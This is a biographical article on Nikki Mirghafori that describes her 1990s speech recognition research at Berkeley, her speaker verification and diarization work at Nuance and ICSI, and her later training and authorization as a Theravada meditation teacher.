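# Nikki Mirghafori: from speech recognition research to Buddhist teaching

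## Doctoral research on speech recognition at Berkeley, 1994–1999

Nikki Mirghafori is an Iranian-born computer scientist and Buddhist teacher. Her doctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley, was on speech recognition, which means turning recorded speech into words. She then worked on recognizing people by their voices, at the speech-technology company Nuance Communications and at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), a research institute in Berkeley. She now teaches in the Theravada tradition, the main branch of Buddhism in Myanmar, Thailand and Sri Lanka, at two Californian centres, Spirit Rock Meditation Center and the Insight Meditation Center. Short biographies such as San Francisco Zen Center's *Nikki Mirghafori* introduce her as an artificial intelligence scientist. *Introducing CCL Guest Teacher*, from CCARE, a compassion research centre at Stanford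 University, also mentions her patents, the international research programs she directed and her graduate teaching at Berkeley. Nearly all her work in artificial intelligence was on speech technology, starting with her doctorate.

### How a recognizer worked in the 1990s

Speech recognizers in the 1990s consisted of separate parts, so a research group could change one part and count the errors again. Most of Mirghafori's early speech papers describe an experiment of this kind. Engineers now commonly train one large neural network to convert sound to text, and Wepner remarks in *When does it harm to be incomplete* that state-of-the-art systems train on more data than any human would.

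In *Multi-Stream Approach To Robust Speech Recognition*, a dissertation from the Oregon Graduate Institute, Sharma (1999) divided speech recognition into feature extraction, probability estimation and decoding. In feature extraction, software cuts the recording into overlapping frames, each a few hundredths of a second long, and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers that describe how the sound's energy is spread over low and high frequencies.

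Next, a neural network takes the list of numbers for a frame and outputs a probability for each phone, which is a single speech sound such as the "s" that opens "seven". For one frame, the output might be 0.7 for "s" and 0.2 for "f", with the remaining 0.1 spread over the other phones. A single frame is weak evidence on its own, since a phone usually lasts for several frames and many phones are similar.

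Decoding therefore needs a model of sequence, and recognizers of the time used the hidden Markov model, a chain of states with one or more for each phone in a word. Each state has a probability of staying there for another frame and a probability of moving on to the next state. The chain for "seven" runs from "s" to the final "n". The decoder compares the possible chains with the whole sequence of frame probabilities and picks the words that fit best, taking into account which words tend to follow others.

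Joining the two parts takes one piece of arithmetic. The network gives the probability of a phone *q* given the sound *x*, while the hidden Markov model needs the reverse, the probability of the sound given the phone. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(*q* | *x*) / P(*q*) = p(*x* | *q*) / p(*x*)

Within one frame, p(*x*) is the same for every phone, so it does not affect which phone scores highest. Dividing the network's output by P(*q*), the phone's overall frequency, is therefore enough. In *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition*, Renals, Nelson Morgan and colleagues (1994) set out the statistical interpretation of neural networks that justifies this step. Mirghafori worked on the hybrid of neural network and hidden Markov model, and she wrote all her speech papers of the 1990s with Morgan, who was at ICSI and Berkeley.

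Researchers measured success by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the light off" and the transcript reads "turn a light", one word is wrong and one is missing out of four, so the word error rate is 50%. Because extra words count, the rate can pass 100%. It remains the most established measure of quality in the field, according to *What the Filler* (Wepner, Eckert and colleagues, 2025). Papers often report an improvement as a share of the older system's errors, so "16% fewer errors" means that a rate of 10% falls to 8.4%.

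### First papers, and the trouble with fast talkers

The earliest item under Mirghafori's name in dblp, a computer science bibliography, is a 1994 paper with Anne Fontaine on file access for mobile computers. *Truth in SPEC benchmarks*, written with Margret Jacoby and the Berkeley computer architect David Patterson, followed in 1995. SPEC benchmarks are standard programs that manufacturers run to publish comparable speed figures for their machines. Mirghafori published nothing further on either subject. Her first speech paper also appeared in 1995, and every later research paper in the dblp list deals with speech or with recordings of people talking. She first practised meditation while in graduate school.

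That first speech paper was about fast talkers. Psychoacoustic studies had shown that human listeners are sensitive to speaking rate, but speech recognizers were much more so. On many of them, fast speakers had two to four times the word error rate of average speakers. In *Fast speakers in large vocabulary continuous speech recognition*, Mirghafori, Fosler and Morgan (1995) considered two explanations. One was that fast speech sounds different. The tongue and lips have less time to reach their positions, the energy falls at somewhat different frequencies, and a network trained on ordinary speech then gives poor probabilities. The other was that fast speakers shorten or drop sounds. Someone in a hurry may say "probably" with two syllables, and then the chain of states for the word contains phones that never occurred in the recording, or requires them to last longer than they did.

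The first explanation would place the fault in the recognizer's network, and the second in its word models. Mirghafori and her co-authors ran exploratory experiments on two collections of recordings: TIMIT, in which experts have labelled the individual phones, and WSJ, in which people read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. They came to believe that both changed sounds and shortened ones were significant sources of error. They then adapted the network to fast speech and substituted word models made for fast speakers. Together, these changes removed about 16% of the fast speakers' word errors.

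Addressing the two suspected causes reduced errors, which is decent support for the explanation. The improvement was modest, though, and most of the excess errors remained in a group whose error rate had been at least double the usual rate. The suspected causes may have been correct but the remedies weak, or there may have been another cause.

Special models for fast speech are useful only if the recognizer can switch them on at the right moment, and outside the laboratory nobody has sorted the speakers beforehand. Mirghafori, Fosler and Morgan addressed this problem in a follow-up paper, *Towards robustness to fast speech in ASR* (automatic speech recognition), in 1996. They compared several measures of speech rate and used recognition technology itself to estimate the rate of new sentences. The estimate identified the fast sentences in the test set, which a rate-dependent version of the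 recognizer could then treat differently. This version made 24.5% fewer errors than the standard hybrid on the fastest sentences of a 1993 *Wall Street Journal* test, and 6.2% fewer on all sentences.

Suppose, for illustration, that a recognizer makes 10 errors per 100 words with average talkers and 20 with fast ones. Cutting the errors for fast talkers by 24.5% would bring them down to about 15 per 100 words, still 50% more than for average talkers.

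If the whole gain came from the fastest sentences, those sentences contained about a quarter of all the errors in the test (6.2 divided by 24.5). Fast speech was then a sizeable part of the recognizer's trouble, though most errors had other causes. The rise from 16% to 24.5% does not measure a year's progress, because the 1995 figure is a share of the errors of fast speakers, while the 1996 figure covers the fastest sentences, whoever spoke them. The change of unit was probably sensible, since the same person speeds up and slows down. Morgan, Fosler and Mirghafori returned to the estimation of speaking rate in one more paper, in 1997, and by 1998 Mirghafori's own publications had moved to a different question.

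### Splitting speech into frequency bands

The new question was whether a recognizer should analyse the whole range of frequencies at once. A multi-band recognizer analyses separate frequency ranges independently and then combines the results. This approach became the subject of Mirghafori's Berkeley dissertation, *A multi-band approach to automatic speech recognition*. Morris's *Some Applications of A Priori Knowledge*, a survey from the Swiss research institute IDIAP, cites the dissertation as a work of 1999, but its reference list gives December 1998 and adds that ICSI reprinted it as technical report TR-99-04, so 1999 is evidently the year of the reprint. *Nelson Morgan*, Neurotree's user-maintained list of Morgan's students, also gives 1998.

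The inspiration for the method was a finding about human hearing. In 1922 Harvey Fletcher, who studied how well people understand speech when part of the frequency range is noisy, arrived at what Morris calls the product-of-errors rule. The error rate for the full range equals the product of the error rates for the separate bands:

P(error) = P(error in band 1) × P(error in band 2) × …

If a listener gets 30% of sounds wrong on each of four bands alone, the rule gives an error rate of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 1%, on all four together. If errors in the bands are independent, this means that people identify a sound correctly whenever any single band is enough to identify it. A machine could match this only with an infallible way of choosing the correct band. Even so, the rule suggested a defence against noise. A whistle or a hum occupies a narrow range of frequencies. In an ordinary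 recognizer it corrupts the measurements for the entire frame, but in a multi-band recognizer it corrupts only one band.

Bourlard, Dupont and colleagues, in *Towards Subband-Based Speech Recognition*, a paper of 1996 with Morgan among its authors, proposed running a separate recognizer on each of a few bands and recombining the results at the level of some unit of speech. In an early form of the method, one neural network per band estimates the phone probabilities, and the system takes a weighted average:

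P(*q* | *x*) ≈ *w*₁P(*q* | *x*₁) + *w*₂P(*q* | *x*₂) + …

where *x*₁ is the part of the sound in the first band and *w*₁ is the trust placed in that band. Several groups worked on the idea together. Sharma thanked Morgan and Mirghafori at ICSI, along with researchers in Belgium, for what she called "our multi-band collaboration", and ICSI supplied the special hardware and software for her experiments.

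Critics objected that multi-band recognition should be inherently worse because dividing the spectrum should discard phonetic information. Phones differ partly in the overall shape of their spectrum, the pattern of peaks and troughs from the lowest frequencies to the highest, and no single band contains that shape. In *Transmissions and transitions*, Mirghafori and Morgan (1998) tested this by calculating phonetic feature transmission for the bands, which measures how much of the information distinguishing classes of sounds survives the analysis. They could not substantiate the objection and reported, "we observe the contrary".

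Morris nevertheless agreed with the critics in part. Simple averaging does not compete with an ordinary recognizer on clean speech, because the bands are not independent and a network confined to one band cannot use the shape of the whole spectrum. His position is closer to Mirghafori and Morgan's than it appears, since they measured how much information the bands carry, while he was concerned with how much of that information a particular combination formula uses. One remedy was to train networks on every combination of bands, as well as on single bands, and average over all of them. Ellis (1999), in *ASR for TICSP*, a set of slides on speech research at ICSI, listed this kind of averaging under the names of Adam Janin and Mirghafori.

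Morris published IDIAP's results with four bands. With noise as loud as the speech but confined to one band, the kind of condition the multi-band method was designed for, the word error rate was 13.5%, compared with 32.7% for the ordinary hybrid. On clean speech, the multi-band system did slightly worse, with an error rate of 9.3% compared with 8.0%.

In a second paper of 1998, on the recognition of spoken numbers, Mirghafori and Morgan kept both analyses, feeding the decoder the multi-band probabilities along with those from the full range. Accuracy improved even on clean speech, where multi-band analysis was least useful by itself, and a similar combination significantly reduced errors on reverberant speech, such as speech recorded in a room with echoes. They also compared the error patterns of the two analyses to find out why the combination worked. Averaging generally helps most when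 the recognizers are about equally accurate and make different errors, and a recognizer that works band by band is likely to make different errors from one that works on the whole spectrum. Spoken numbers are an easy test, though, because their vocabulary is tiny compared with that of newspaper sentences, so the improvement might not carry over to ordinary prose.

### Letting the bands drift apart

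*Transmissions and transitions* also examined an assumption that multi-band researchers often made, that the change from one phone to the next happens at different times in different bands. Wilkinson and Russell give an example in *Progress Towards Improved Speech Modelling Using Asynchronous Sub-Bands & Formant Frequencies*. A hissing consonant has its energy above about 2,500 hertz, while the main resonances of the vowel beside it lie between 300 and 3,000 hertz. The hiss may continue briefly after the vowel has begun, and the length of the overlap can vary each time someone says the word. Mirghafori and Morgan measured the lags in each band and confirmed the assumption.

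This suggested that a recognizer should allow for the lags. Merging the bands at every frame requires them all to be at the same point of the same phone at once, while merging them only at the end of a phone or syllable lets each band move through that unit at its own pace. In 1998, Mirghafori and Morgan thought multi-band analysis was particularly useful with this later merging.

Mirghafori and Morgan tested the idea directly in *Sooner or later* (1999), using two techniques for loosening the timing. The first, hidden Markov model decomposition, builds a joint model whose states combine the bands' positions, such as "low band in the vowel, high band still in the consonant". The second, two-level dynamic programming, scores each band separately over a stretch of time and then searches for the best way to join the stretches. From these experiments and other groups' work, they concluded that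 loosening the timing for every transition between phones "does not consistently and significantly reduce the word error rate".

This is consistent with the lags they had measured the year before. Those lags are real, but they vary with the sounds involved. When a hiss runs into a vowel, the high and low bands are likely to change at different times, while between two neighbouring vowels they may change almost together. A recognizer that lets its bands misalign freely can follow the real lags, but it can just as easily produce lags that no speaker would. Wrong words then fit the recording better along with the right ones, which cancels the advantage. The search also becomes much larger, because with four bands and three states per phone, complete freedom within the phone allows 81 combinations of states instead of 3.

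Mirghafori and Morgan likewise concluded that the best amount of drift must depend on which classes of phone are meeting and on the statistics of the training data. The training data is an obstacle because setting a separate limit for each kind of transition requires enough recorded examples of each, and some kinds are rare. Morris interpreted the evidence to mean that asynchrony had so far brought no significant improvement. Some other laboratories did report fewer errors with it, so "consistently" may be the most important word in the 1999 verdict.

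ICSI kept looking for transitions where letting the bands drift apart might help. Ellis (1999) described this work in *RESPITE progress report*, slides from September 1999 for a European project on recognizing speech from partial information. Barry Chen was investigating at ICSI whether asynchrony mattered between certain bands, between certain sounds, or in particular directions. His group had re-estimated the transition probabilities in a four-band model whose bands could drift apart by a single state, and Ellis reported "no improvement yet".

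## Recognizing voices at Nuance and ICSI, 2000–2013

By 2000 Mirghafori was working at Nuance Communications in Menlo Park, California, and had moved from speech recognition to speaker verification, which means deciding from a voice whether a caller is who he or she claims to be. Speaker verification depends on the differences between voices that make speech recognition harder, as the fast talkers had shown. Its uses included telephone banking and share dealing.

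### How a telephone system checks a voice

A customer first enrols by saying a phrase, such as a string of digits, a few times. Software reduces each frame of the recording to numbers, as in speech recognition, and then builds a Gaussian mixture model, a set of overlapping bell curves that together describe the numbers this voice tends to produce. Each curve has a centre, a spread and a weight, which is the share of the speech that falls under it. A few seconds of speech are not enough to build this model from scratch, so the system starts with a general model of many speakers and adjusts it towards the new voice.

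When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, the system scores the call. Heck and Mirghafori (2000), in *On-Line Unsupervised Adaptation in Speaker Verification*, used this score:

score = (1/*T*) Σ [log p(*x*ₜ | customer) − log p(*x*ₜ | impostors)]

Here *T* is the number of frames, *x*ₜ is the sound in frame *t*, and the two probabilities come from the customer's model and a model of the impostor population. A score of 0 means both models fit the call equally well. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.4 means a typical frame is about 1.5 times as probable under the customer's model as under the impostor model.

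The system accepts callers who score above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers. To compare systems, researchers quote the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two mistakes are equally common. At an equal error rate of 5%, the system accepts one impostor in 20 and rejects one genuine customer in 20. This rate measures how well the scores separate impostors from genuine customers, but a bank may choose a quite different threshold.

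Telephone handsets change the sound of a voice in different ways, so a model built from one short enrolment partly describes the customer's phone. Earlier studies had found that the handset was the largest source of mismatch between enrolment and later calls. In Heck and Mirghafori's recordings, the equal error rate for people who enrolled on a landline was 3.81% when they called from a landline and 8.33% when they called from a mobile phone. For people who enrolled on a mobile, it was 5.27% on a mobile and 7.80% on a landline.

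### Learning from later calls

Larry Heck, her co-author at Nuance, had already worked on a partial remedy, speaker model synthesis. Engineers build a general model for each type of handset from one common model, so that every bell curve in the landline model has a counterpart in the mobile model. If a curve's centre is at 3.0 in the general landline model and at 3.5 in the general mobile model, the system adds 0.5 to the corresponding centre in the customer's own landline model. It multiplies the spreads and weights by the ratios between the two general models. The result is a guess at how the customer would sound on a mobile phone, made before he or she has used one.

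In their 2000 paper, Heck and Mirghafori added learning from real calls. After each successful verification, the system updated the customer's model with the new speech. The learning was unsupervised, meaning nobody told the system whether the caller was genuine. They also wanted to keep enrolment to a single session, store no more data per customer, and avoid making the system worse on the phone the customer had enrolled with.

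They met the last two requirements by reversing the synthesis. If a customer enrolled on an office phone and later calls from a pay phone, the system converts what it has learned on the pay phone into office-phone terms, adds it to the stored model and saves only that model. The conversion is reversible, so the system can recover the exact pay-phone version on the next call. With the three types of handset in the experiments, this took a third of the storage that separate models would have needed. Learning on one handset also improved recognition on the others.

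The obvious danger is an impostor who gets past the threshold. The system then learns the impostor's voice as if it were the customer's, and the next attack becomes easier. Heck and Mirghafori therefore made the influence of each call depend on how comfortably the caller had passed:

*W* = 1 − exp(−(score − threshold)² / 2*b*²)

*W* is the weight given to the new speech, and *b* is a constant that controls how quickly the system adapts. A score below the threshold causes no update, and neither does a score exactly at the threshold, where the weight is 1 − 1 = 0. The weight is 1 − e^(−1/2), or about 0.39, at *b* above the threshold and 1 − e^(−2), or about 0.86, at 2*b* above it. A larger *b* makes the system adapt more slowly, and when *b* is 0, every accepted call counts in full.

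The update also used a forgetting factor, which gave older speech less weight so that the model could follow a voice as it changed over months or years. Separate smoothing factors let the centres of the bell curves adjust before their spreads, because estimating a spread reliably takes more speech.

For the test, Heck and Mirghafori built 5,222 speaker models, each from three repetitions of eight Japanese digits. They measured the equal error rate, updated every model with one more eight-digit utterance, and measured again on speech they had held back. They repeated this until each model had been updated with eight calls. One call in eight came from an impostor. The equal error rate fell from 5.67% to 4.09% after one call, 3.02% after four and 2.21% after eight, a reduction of 61%.

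For comparison, they ran a version that always knew who was calling and learned only from genuine speech. Its error rate was 0.91% after seven calls. The system without this information made considerably more errors, though still well under half as many as it had originally.

The test used thousands of models, but the recordings came from only 40 people, who made four calls each. The researchers produced the models by training on different combinations of digit strings. That is a reasonable way to study learning when recordings are scarce, but 40 people is a small sample for predicting how well the technology would work for a bank's customers.

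Heck and Mirghafori (2001) measured the effects of smoothing and learning from calls separately in a workshop paper with the same main title. Smoothing lowered the error rate at enrolment, before the system had learned from any calls, from 5.67% to 4.33%. After eight calls, a system without smoothing reached 2.35%, close to the full system's 2.21%, so learning from calls accounts for most of the final reduction in errors.

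They also tested the weight *W* on another set of recordings, with a threshold of 0 and *b* at 0.4. For models that had learned from an impostor's speech, the weight cut the equal error rate from 6.32% to 4.83%. For the others, the rate rose slightly, from 1.86% to 2.05%, because the weight also slows learning from genuine callers. Overall, the rate fell from 3.54% to 3.00%. The overall result depends on how often impostors call, and Mirghafori and Heck later acknowledged that the test's rate of one call in eight was high by real-world standards.

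### When learning lets impostors in

After a model had learned from several calls, both genuine callers and impostors scored higher, a side effect that the equal error rate did not show. One likely reason is that a model trained on more speech fits any voice reading digits over a telephone somewhat better. If the threshold stays the same, more impostors pass, and the system then learns from their speech too.

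Mirghafori and Heck (2002), in *An Adaptive Speaker Verification System*, proposed giving each customer a separate threshold and recalculating it whenever the model changed. The system keeps a batch of recordings by other people and scores all of them against the customer's model. From the average *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of those scores, it works out how unusual a new caller's score would be for an impostor:

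normalized score = (score − *μ*) / *σ*

The operator chooses an acceptable rate of false acceptances. If impostor scores follow the normal curve, a limit of 5% means accepting only normalized scores above 1.64. If the batch averages −1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is −1.0 + 1.64 × 0.5, or −0.18. If learning lifts the batch's average to −0.7, the threshold rises to 0.12.

The normal curve was slightly wrong for rare high scores, which are the ones that matter to a bank, so the researchers used a curve measured from real recordings instead. With a target of 1% false acceptances, the normal curve gave 1.18% and the measured one 0.94%. A batch of as few as 30 recordings was enough to improve accuracy. Recordings picked at random worked better than ones picked to differ as much as possible, perhaps because the second method favoured unusual recordings. The researchers cut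 the computation by 99% by using only every twelfth frame and the most relevant bell curves.

They then repeated the eight-call experiment on Japanese digits, with and without the individual thresholds.

| System | False acceptances | False rejections | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, before learning | 1.10% | 25.43% | 7.13% |
| Fixed threshold, after learning | 4.23% | 1.39% | 2.30% |
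| Individual thresholds, before learning | 1.10% | 33.70% | 7.75% |
| Individual thresholds, after learning | 1.26% | 6.96% | 3.07% |

With a fixed threshold, the equal error rate fell by two-thirds while false acceptances nearly quadrupled. The equal error rate fell because the scores of customers and impostors moved further apart, and false acceptances rose because both sets of scores moved up. Individual thresholds prevented almost all of the rise in false acceptances. They also reduced the rate at which impostors' speech corrupted the models, from 10.14% to 5.96% in the last round of learning.

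The individual thresholds also produced five times as many false rejections after learning, and a higher equal error rate. Mirghafori and Heck thought this justifiable given the harm corrupted models can do. Whether a bank would agree depends on how many of its callers are impostors. If one call in 1,000 came from an impostor, the individual thresholds would stop about three more impostors in every 100,000 calls and turn away about 5,600 more genuine customers. In this test, raising the fixed threshold might have balanced the two errors better. In a real service, though, some customers call weekly and others once a year, so their scores drift by different amounts and no single increase would suit them all.

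The method's accuracy also depended on what the people in the batch were saying. On an English test whose impostors spoke the same digits as the batch, a target of 6% false acceptances produced a rate of 6.01%. On Japanese digits that matched less closely, the same target produced 9.08%. Mirghafori and Matthieu Hébert wrote another paper on thresholds in 2004, and they also wrote about searching recordings for impostors who would make a harder test.

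### Two patents

Heck and Mirghafori patented the method of learning from calls in *Method and system for on-line unsupervised adaptation in speaker verification*, which Patent Leaderboard's *N. Nikki Mirghafori* dates to October 12, 2004. They describe a caller who asks for a bank balance, and say a Nuance product, Nuance 7, could do the checking. They write that the model may not be updated when confidence is very high, because it is already accurate, but their formula gives such a call nearly full weight.

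Patent Leaderboard lists one other patent in her name. *Systems, methods, and media for generating hierarchical fused risk scores* (Zeppenfeld, Mirghafori and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to detect fraud by comparing voices. The inventors filed the application in March 2012, and the patent belongs to Verint Americas. Verification compares a caller with one customer, whereas this system compares the caller with a database of known fraudsters and another of people with no link to fraud. It produces a single risk score for call-centre staff from the voice scores and other information, which can include the length of the call and the caller's behaviour in the telephone queue.

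### Meetings, laughter and who spoke when

Mirghafori's papers with the speech group at ICSI resumed in 2004, the year of her last papers with Hébert. The dblp list for that year includes two papers on a system for transcribing meetings, which ICSI built with the research institute SRI and the University of Washington. Meetings are harder to transcribe than dictation because people interrupt each other and may sit far from the microphone. A transcript is also of limited use if it does not show who was speaking. Much of her later work concerned what a machine could extract from such recordings besides the words. The papers she co-authored in 2006 and 2007 include studies of how to detect where sentences end and how to identify the most dominant person in a meeting.

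Speaker diarization means working out who spoke when in a recording. Unlike verification, it starts without any enrolled voices, and often without knowing how many people are present. The software finds the stretches of speech, cuts them where the speaker seems to change, and groups the pieces that sound alike. In 2006, Mirghafori and Chuck Wooters wrote about the kinds of recording that make this difficult. She returned to diarization errors in 2012 and 2013 with Gerald Friedland and Mary Knox, a Berkeley doctoral student.

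Knox's thesis, *Speaker Diarization*, covers the same material as those two papers. She analysed how six leading systems performed on the same set of meetings from 2009 and found that all of them did worse on short stretches of speech and near changes of speaker. Short stretches contributed little to the total error, because most of the speaking time was in stretches longer than 2.5 seconds. Changes of speaker contributed much more. In every system, over 33% of the errors fell within half a second of a change when there was a single distant microphone, and over 40% when there were several.

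Knox used this result to modify ICSI's own system. Like many others, it had a minimum duration, which required the software to stay with one speaker for a certain time before switching to another. This rule prevents rapid, spurious switches between speakers, but it can also make the software miss a quick exchange. With several microphones, Knox's alternative reduced the error in assigning speakers by 12%, and the largest gains came close to the changes of speaker, as the analysis had suggested. With one microphone, the reduction was only 3%.

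In *Automatic laughter detection using neural networks*, Knox and Mirghafori (2007) sought to detect laughter in recordings so that a system might eventually use it as another clue to a speaker's identity. Earlier researchers had divided recordings into segments beforehand and used software only to classify whether each segment contained laughter. Knox and Mirghafori instead used a neural network to classify every frame of ICSI's recorded meetings, which also gave more exact start and end times. The best combination of inputs described the shape of the spectrum, the pitch and how regularly the sound repeated. It achieved an equal error rate of 7.9%, the first result of its kind on those recordings.

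That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because people laugh for only a small part of most meetings. If 50 frames out of 1,000 contained laughter, a detector at this setting would find about 46 of them and wrongly mark about 75 others as laughter. In 2008, Knox, Morgan and Mirghafori published a follow-up paper on dividing meetings into laughter and everything else.

### Habits of speech, and difficult speakers

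ICSI's work on speaker recognition, which includes verification, could use much more speech than eight digits. In *ICSI's 2005 speaker recognition system*, Mirghafori, Hatch and colleagues (2005) combined four recognizers. One, from SRI, was a Gaussian mixture model of the kind Nuance used. The other three used longer-term habits, such as how a person pronounces certain common words and which speech sounds tend to follow each other. These three improved significantly with more training data, which makes sense, since habits show only over time. The combined system was among the best in that year's evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

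Howard Lei, another Berkeley doctoral student, wrote five papers with Mirghafori between 2007 and 2012. They first used particular words to compare speakers, and later studied which parts of a recording reveal the most about a voice. In *Data selection with kurtosis and nasality features for speaker recognition*, Lei and Mirghafori (2011) selected speech partly by how nasal it was. Sounds such as "m" and "n" resonate in the nose, whose shape a speaker can hardly change. Combining systems built on the selected speech with a baseline that used all the speech gave about a 24% improvement over the baseline alone. In his thesis, *Structured Approaches to Data Selection for Speaker Recognition*, Lei added that selecting data also had a practical benefit, because the newest collections of recordings took up hundreds of gigabytes.

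A third student, Lara Stoll, studied speakers who were hard for the systems to recognize. Mirghafori and Heck had raised this problem in 2002, arguing that a low average error rate was not enough if the system worked very badly for some customers. The title page of Stoll (2011), *Finding Difficult Speakers in Automatic Speaker Recognition*, lists Mirghafori and Morgan as co-chairs of the doctoral committee. It lists her as "Dr." and the other three members as "Professor", so she was supervising doctoral research at Berkeley without a professor's title. According to her biographies, she also taught at the graduate level and directed international research programs.

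### The size of the record

Some of her biographies credit her with more than 40 papers. dblp lists 31 entries, including a mindfulness session at a 2016 speech conference, and omits at least two workshop papers, a 2001 paper with Heck and one on ICSI's 2005 system. Leaving out the session and adding those two papers, her dissertation and her two patents brings the total to 35. Technical reports and other minor publications could plausibly make up the difference, so the higher figure is credible if it includes them.

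Her output peaked in 2007, with eight papers. She published two more in 2008, the year she received authorization to teach Buddhism, and then none until 2011. Her last research paper listed in dblp is the 2013 one on diarization, written with Knox and Friedland.

Her biographies differ on what she did afterwards. The meditation app Waking Up describes her in the present tense as affiliated with Berkeley, managing research teams and consulting for technology start-ups. New York Insight Meditation Center describes her time as a Berkeley academic in the past tense. She may well have kept working in technology after 2013, since managing and consulting need not produce papers, but her published research had stopped.

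## Buddhist training and authorization to teach

In 2013, the year of her last research paper, Mirghafori started a four-year course for Buddhist retreat teachers. By then she had been meditating for about two decades, and a Burmese monk had told her to teach.

### From Persian poetry to a desert retreat

Mirghafori grew up in Tehran and moved to the United States in her teens. As a teenager she read the original Persian verse of Rumi and Hafez, medieval poets who drew on Islamic mysticism. She told Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, that she sensed a kind of knowledge in their words, which made her want to end her "existential angst". During her doctorate at Berkeley she took up breath meditation and guided imagery, in which the meditator pictures a scene to calm the body or mind.

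An illness later led her to try a silent retreat. In an interview with Spirit Rock, she recalled that a friend first took her to the Insight Meditation Center (IMC) for a couple of evenings with its founding teacher, Gil Fronsdal, and then to an introductory day at Spirit Rock. In 2003 she went on a ten-day retreat at Yucca Valley, in the Californian desert, where she met individually with teachers including Jack Kornfield. Kornfield had trained as a monk in Thailand, India and Burma, and was a founding teacher of Spirit Rock and the Insight Meditation Society (IMS) in Barre, Massachusetts. She told Tricycle that she was "completely hooked" after the retreat.

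All three centres teach in the Theravada tradition, whose scriptures are the Pali Canon, a collection of discourses, monastic rules and analytical texts in the ancient Indian language Pali. The centres' main practice is vipassana, or insight meditation. Meditators closely watch their sensations, feelings and thoughts change, to see for themselves that none of these lasts or is a fixed self. Most students are lay people who come for an evening, a day or a few weeks.

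According to *Nikki Mirghafori's most recent Dharma talks*, a podcast feed from Dharma Seed, an archive of Buddhist recordings, she was introduced to yoga and contemplative practice in the early 1980s, to meditation in 1991 and to Theravada Buddhism in 2003. Tricycle also places meditation before Theravada. The two accounts agree if she was already a graduate student in 1991, seven years before her doctorate, which would be a long but not unusual time to complete one.

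The Spirit Rock interview is dated January 1, 2013, but that must be too early, because its introduction mentions a training course that ran from 2013 to 2016. In the interview, Mirghafori says she was introduced to Theravada "about 14 years ago". Counting from the page's date gives 1999, which seems to contradict the third date. If she gave the interview in 2016, the year would be about 2002, close to the 2003 she gives for the retreat.

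### Concentration and analysis under Pa Auk

Mirghafori's most important teacher was Pa Auk Sayadaw, a Burmese monk (*sayadaw* is a title for a senior monk). She studied with him for a total of six months, on the two occasions, the first in 2008, when he taught at the Forest Refuge, the IMS centre for long retreats in Barre. In a Vox article, *The Surprising Benefits of Contemplating Your Death*, Samuel (2020) writes that Mirghafori trained with a meditation master in Myanmar. Mirghafori's own account mentions only Barre, so Samuel may have confused the teacher's country with the place where he taught her.

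Pa Auk's method follows the *Visuddhimagga*, a fifth-century Theravada manual, and usually begins with concentration. The meditator attends to the breath where it touches the nostrils or upper lip and keeps returning to it. With enough practice, a steady light may appear in the mind. The meditator then attends to the light instead of the breath and, if completely absorbed in it, enters the first jhana.

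The jhanas are a series of states of deepening concentration. The first has five features: placing attention on the object, keeping it there, joy, happiness and one-pointedness. In the second jhana, the mind no longer has to place or hold its attention. In the third, joy fades and a quieter happiness remains, and in the fourth, equanimity replaces the happiness. Four further states have increasingly subtle, nonphysical objects, starting with boundless space.

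Pa Auk's students then use this concentration to analyse matter and mind. In its biography of Mirghafori, the Insight Retreat Center calls this part of her training "Abhidhamma-style" vipassana. The Abhidhamma is the section of the Pali Canon that breaks experience down into its smallest parts.

To examine matter, the student searches the body for twelve qualities, such as hardness, heaviness, warmth and pushing, which belong to the four traditional elements of earth, water, fire and wind. As concentration deepens, the body is supposed to stop appearing solid and break up into tiny particles that arise and vanish very quickly. The student examines these particles and finds at least eight components in each: the four elements, colour, smell, taste and nutriment.

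The student then does the same with the mind. In the Abhidhamma, even seeing a cup is a rapid series of separate moments of consciousness, in which the mind turns to the object, sees it, receives it, investigates it and reacts. Each moment has its own accompanying factors, such as attention, feeling and intention. After tracing the causes of these events, including causes in past lives, the student contemplates each component as impermanent, unsatisfactory and not a self. Many other vipassana teachers have their students observe change from the start, without jhana or this analysis into components.

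Teachers disagree about how deep a state must be to count as jhana. Pa Auk's standard is among the most demanding, requiring absorption so complete that the meditator hears nothing, while others, including the American teacher Leigh Brasington, teach lighter states under the same name. In the analysis of matter, a student who has learned the eight components beforehand may find all eight because she is looking for them, so the experience is weak evidence that matter has this structure. The exercise could still serve its purpose, which is to loosen a person's sense of being one solid thing. Mirghafori told Tricycle that studying with Pa Auk had changed her life and that the fire of angst "was extinguished at last".

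### An instruction to teach

Pa Auk wanted Mirghafori to become a nun. She recalled in the Spirit Rock interview that almost every day he made a cutting gesture at his head and told her to shave hers. Once, when he forgot, she reminded him, and he burst out laughing.

He also told her repeatedly to teach Buddhism, preferably at the university. It did not seem appropriate to refuse, so she thanked him and pointed out that she taught computer science there. She had no intention of becoming a Buddhist teacher, and according to Tricycle she told nobody about the authorization for years.

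Authorization is a teacher's or centre's formal permission to teach. Theravada Buddhism has no central body that licenses lay teachers, so the value of an authorization depends on who gives it and how well they know the student. Pa Auk authorized Mirghafori to teach the jhanas and his analytical form of vipassana, but this did not bring her a post or any students. It was his personal judgement after teaching her for no more than six months, though she practised full-time and had frequent interviews during that period.

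The centres where she teaches describe the event in different terms. According to the Insight Meditation Society, Pa Auk "instructed her to teach", while Insight Meditation Center's *Teachers and Dharma Leaders* uses "authorized" and Tricycle uses "empowered". "Instructed" is closest to her own account. The Insight Retreat Center also calls her a "lineage holder". This term fits the other accounts better if it means that she is one of the people Pa Auk has approved to pass on his teaching, rather than his successor.

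### UCLA, Stanford and the four-year training

Mirghafori started teaching meditation because of a training course, not directly because of Pa Auk's authorization. A few years after 2008, she wanted company in her practice and considered a Spirit Rock programme for experienced students. A friend thought she was past that stage and suggested a new course at the Mindful Awareness Research Center of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). It turned out to be a teacher training with a substantial teaching requirement. She began giving six-week mindfulness courses and found that she enjoyed teaching.

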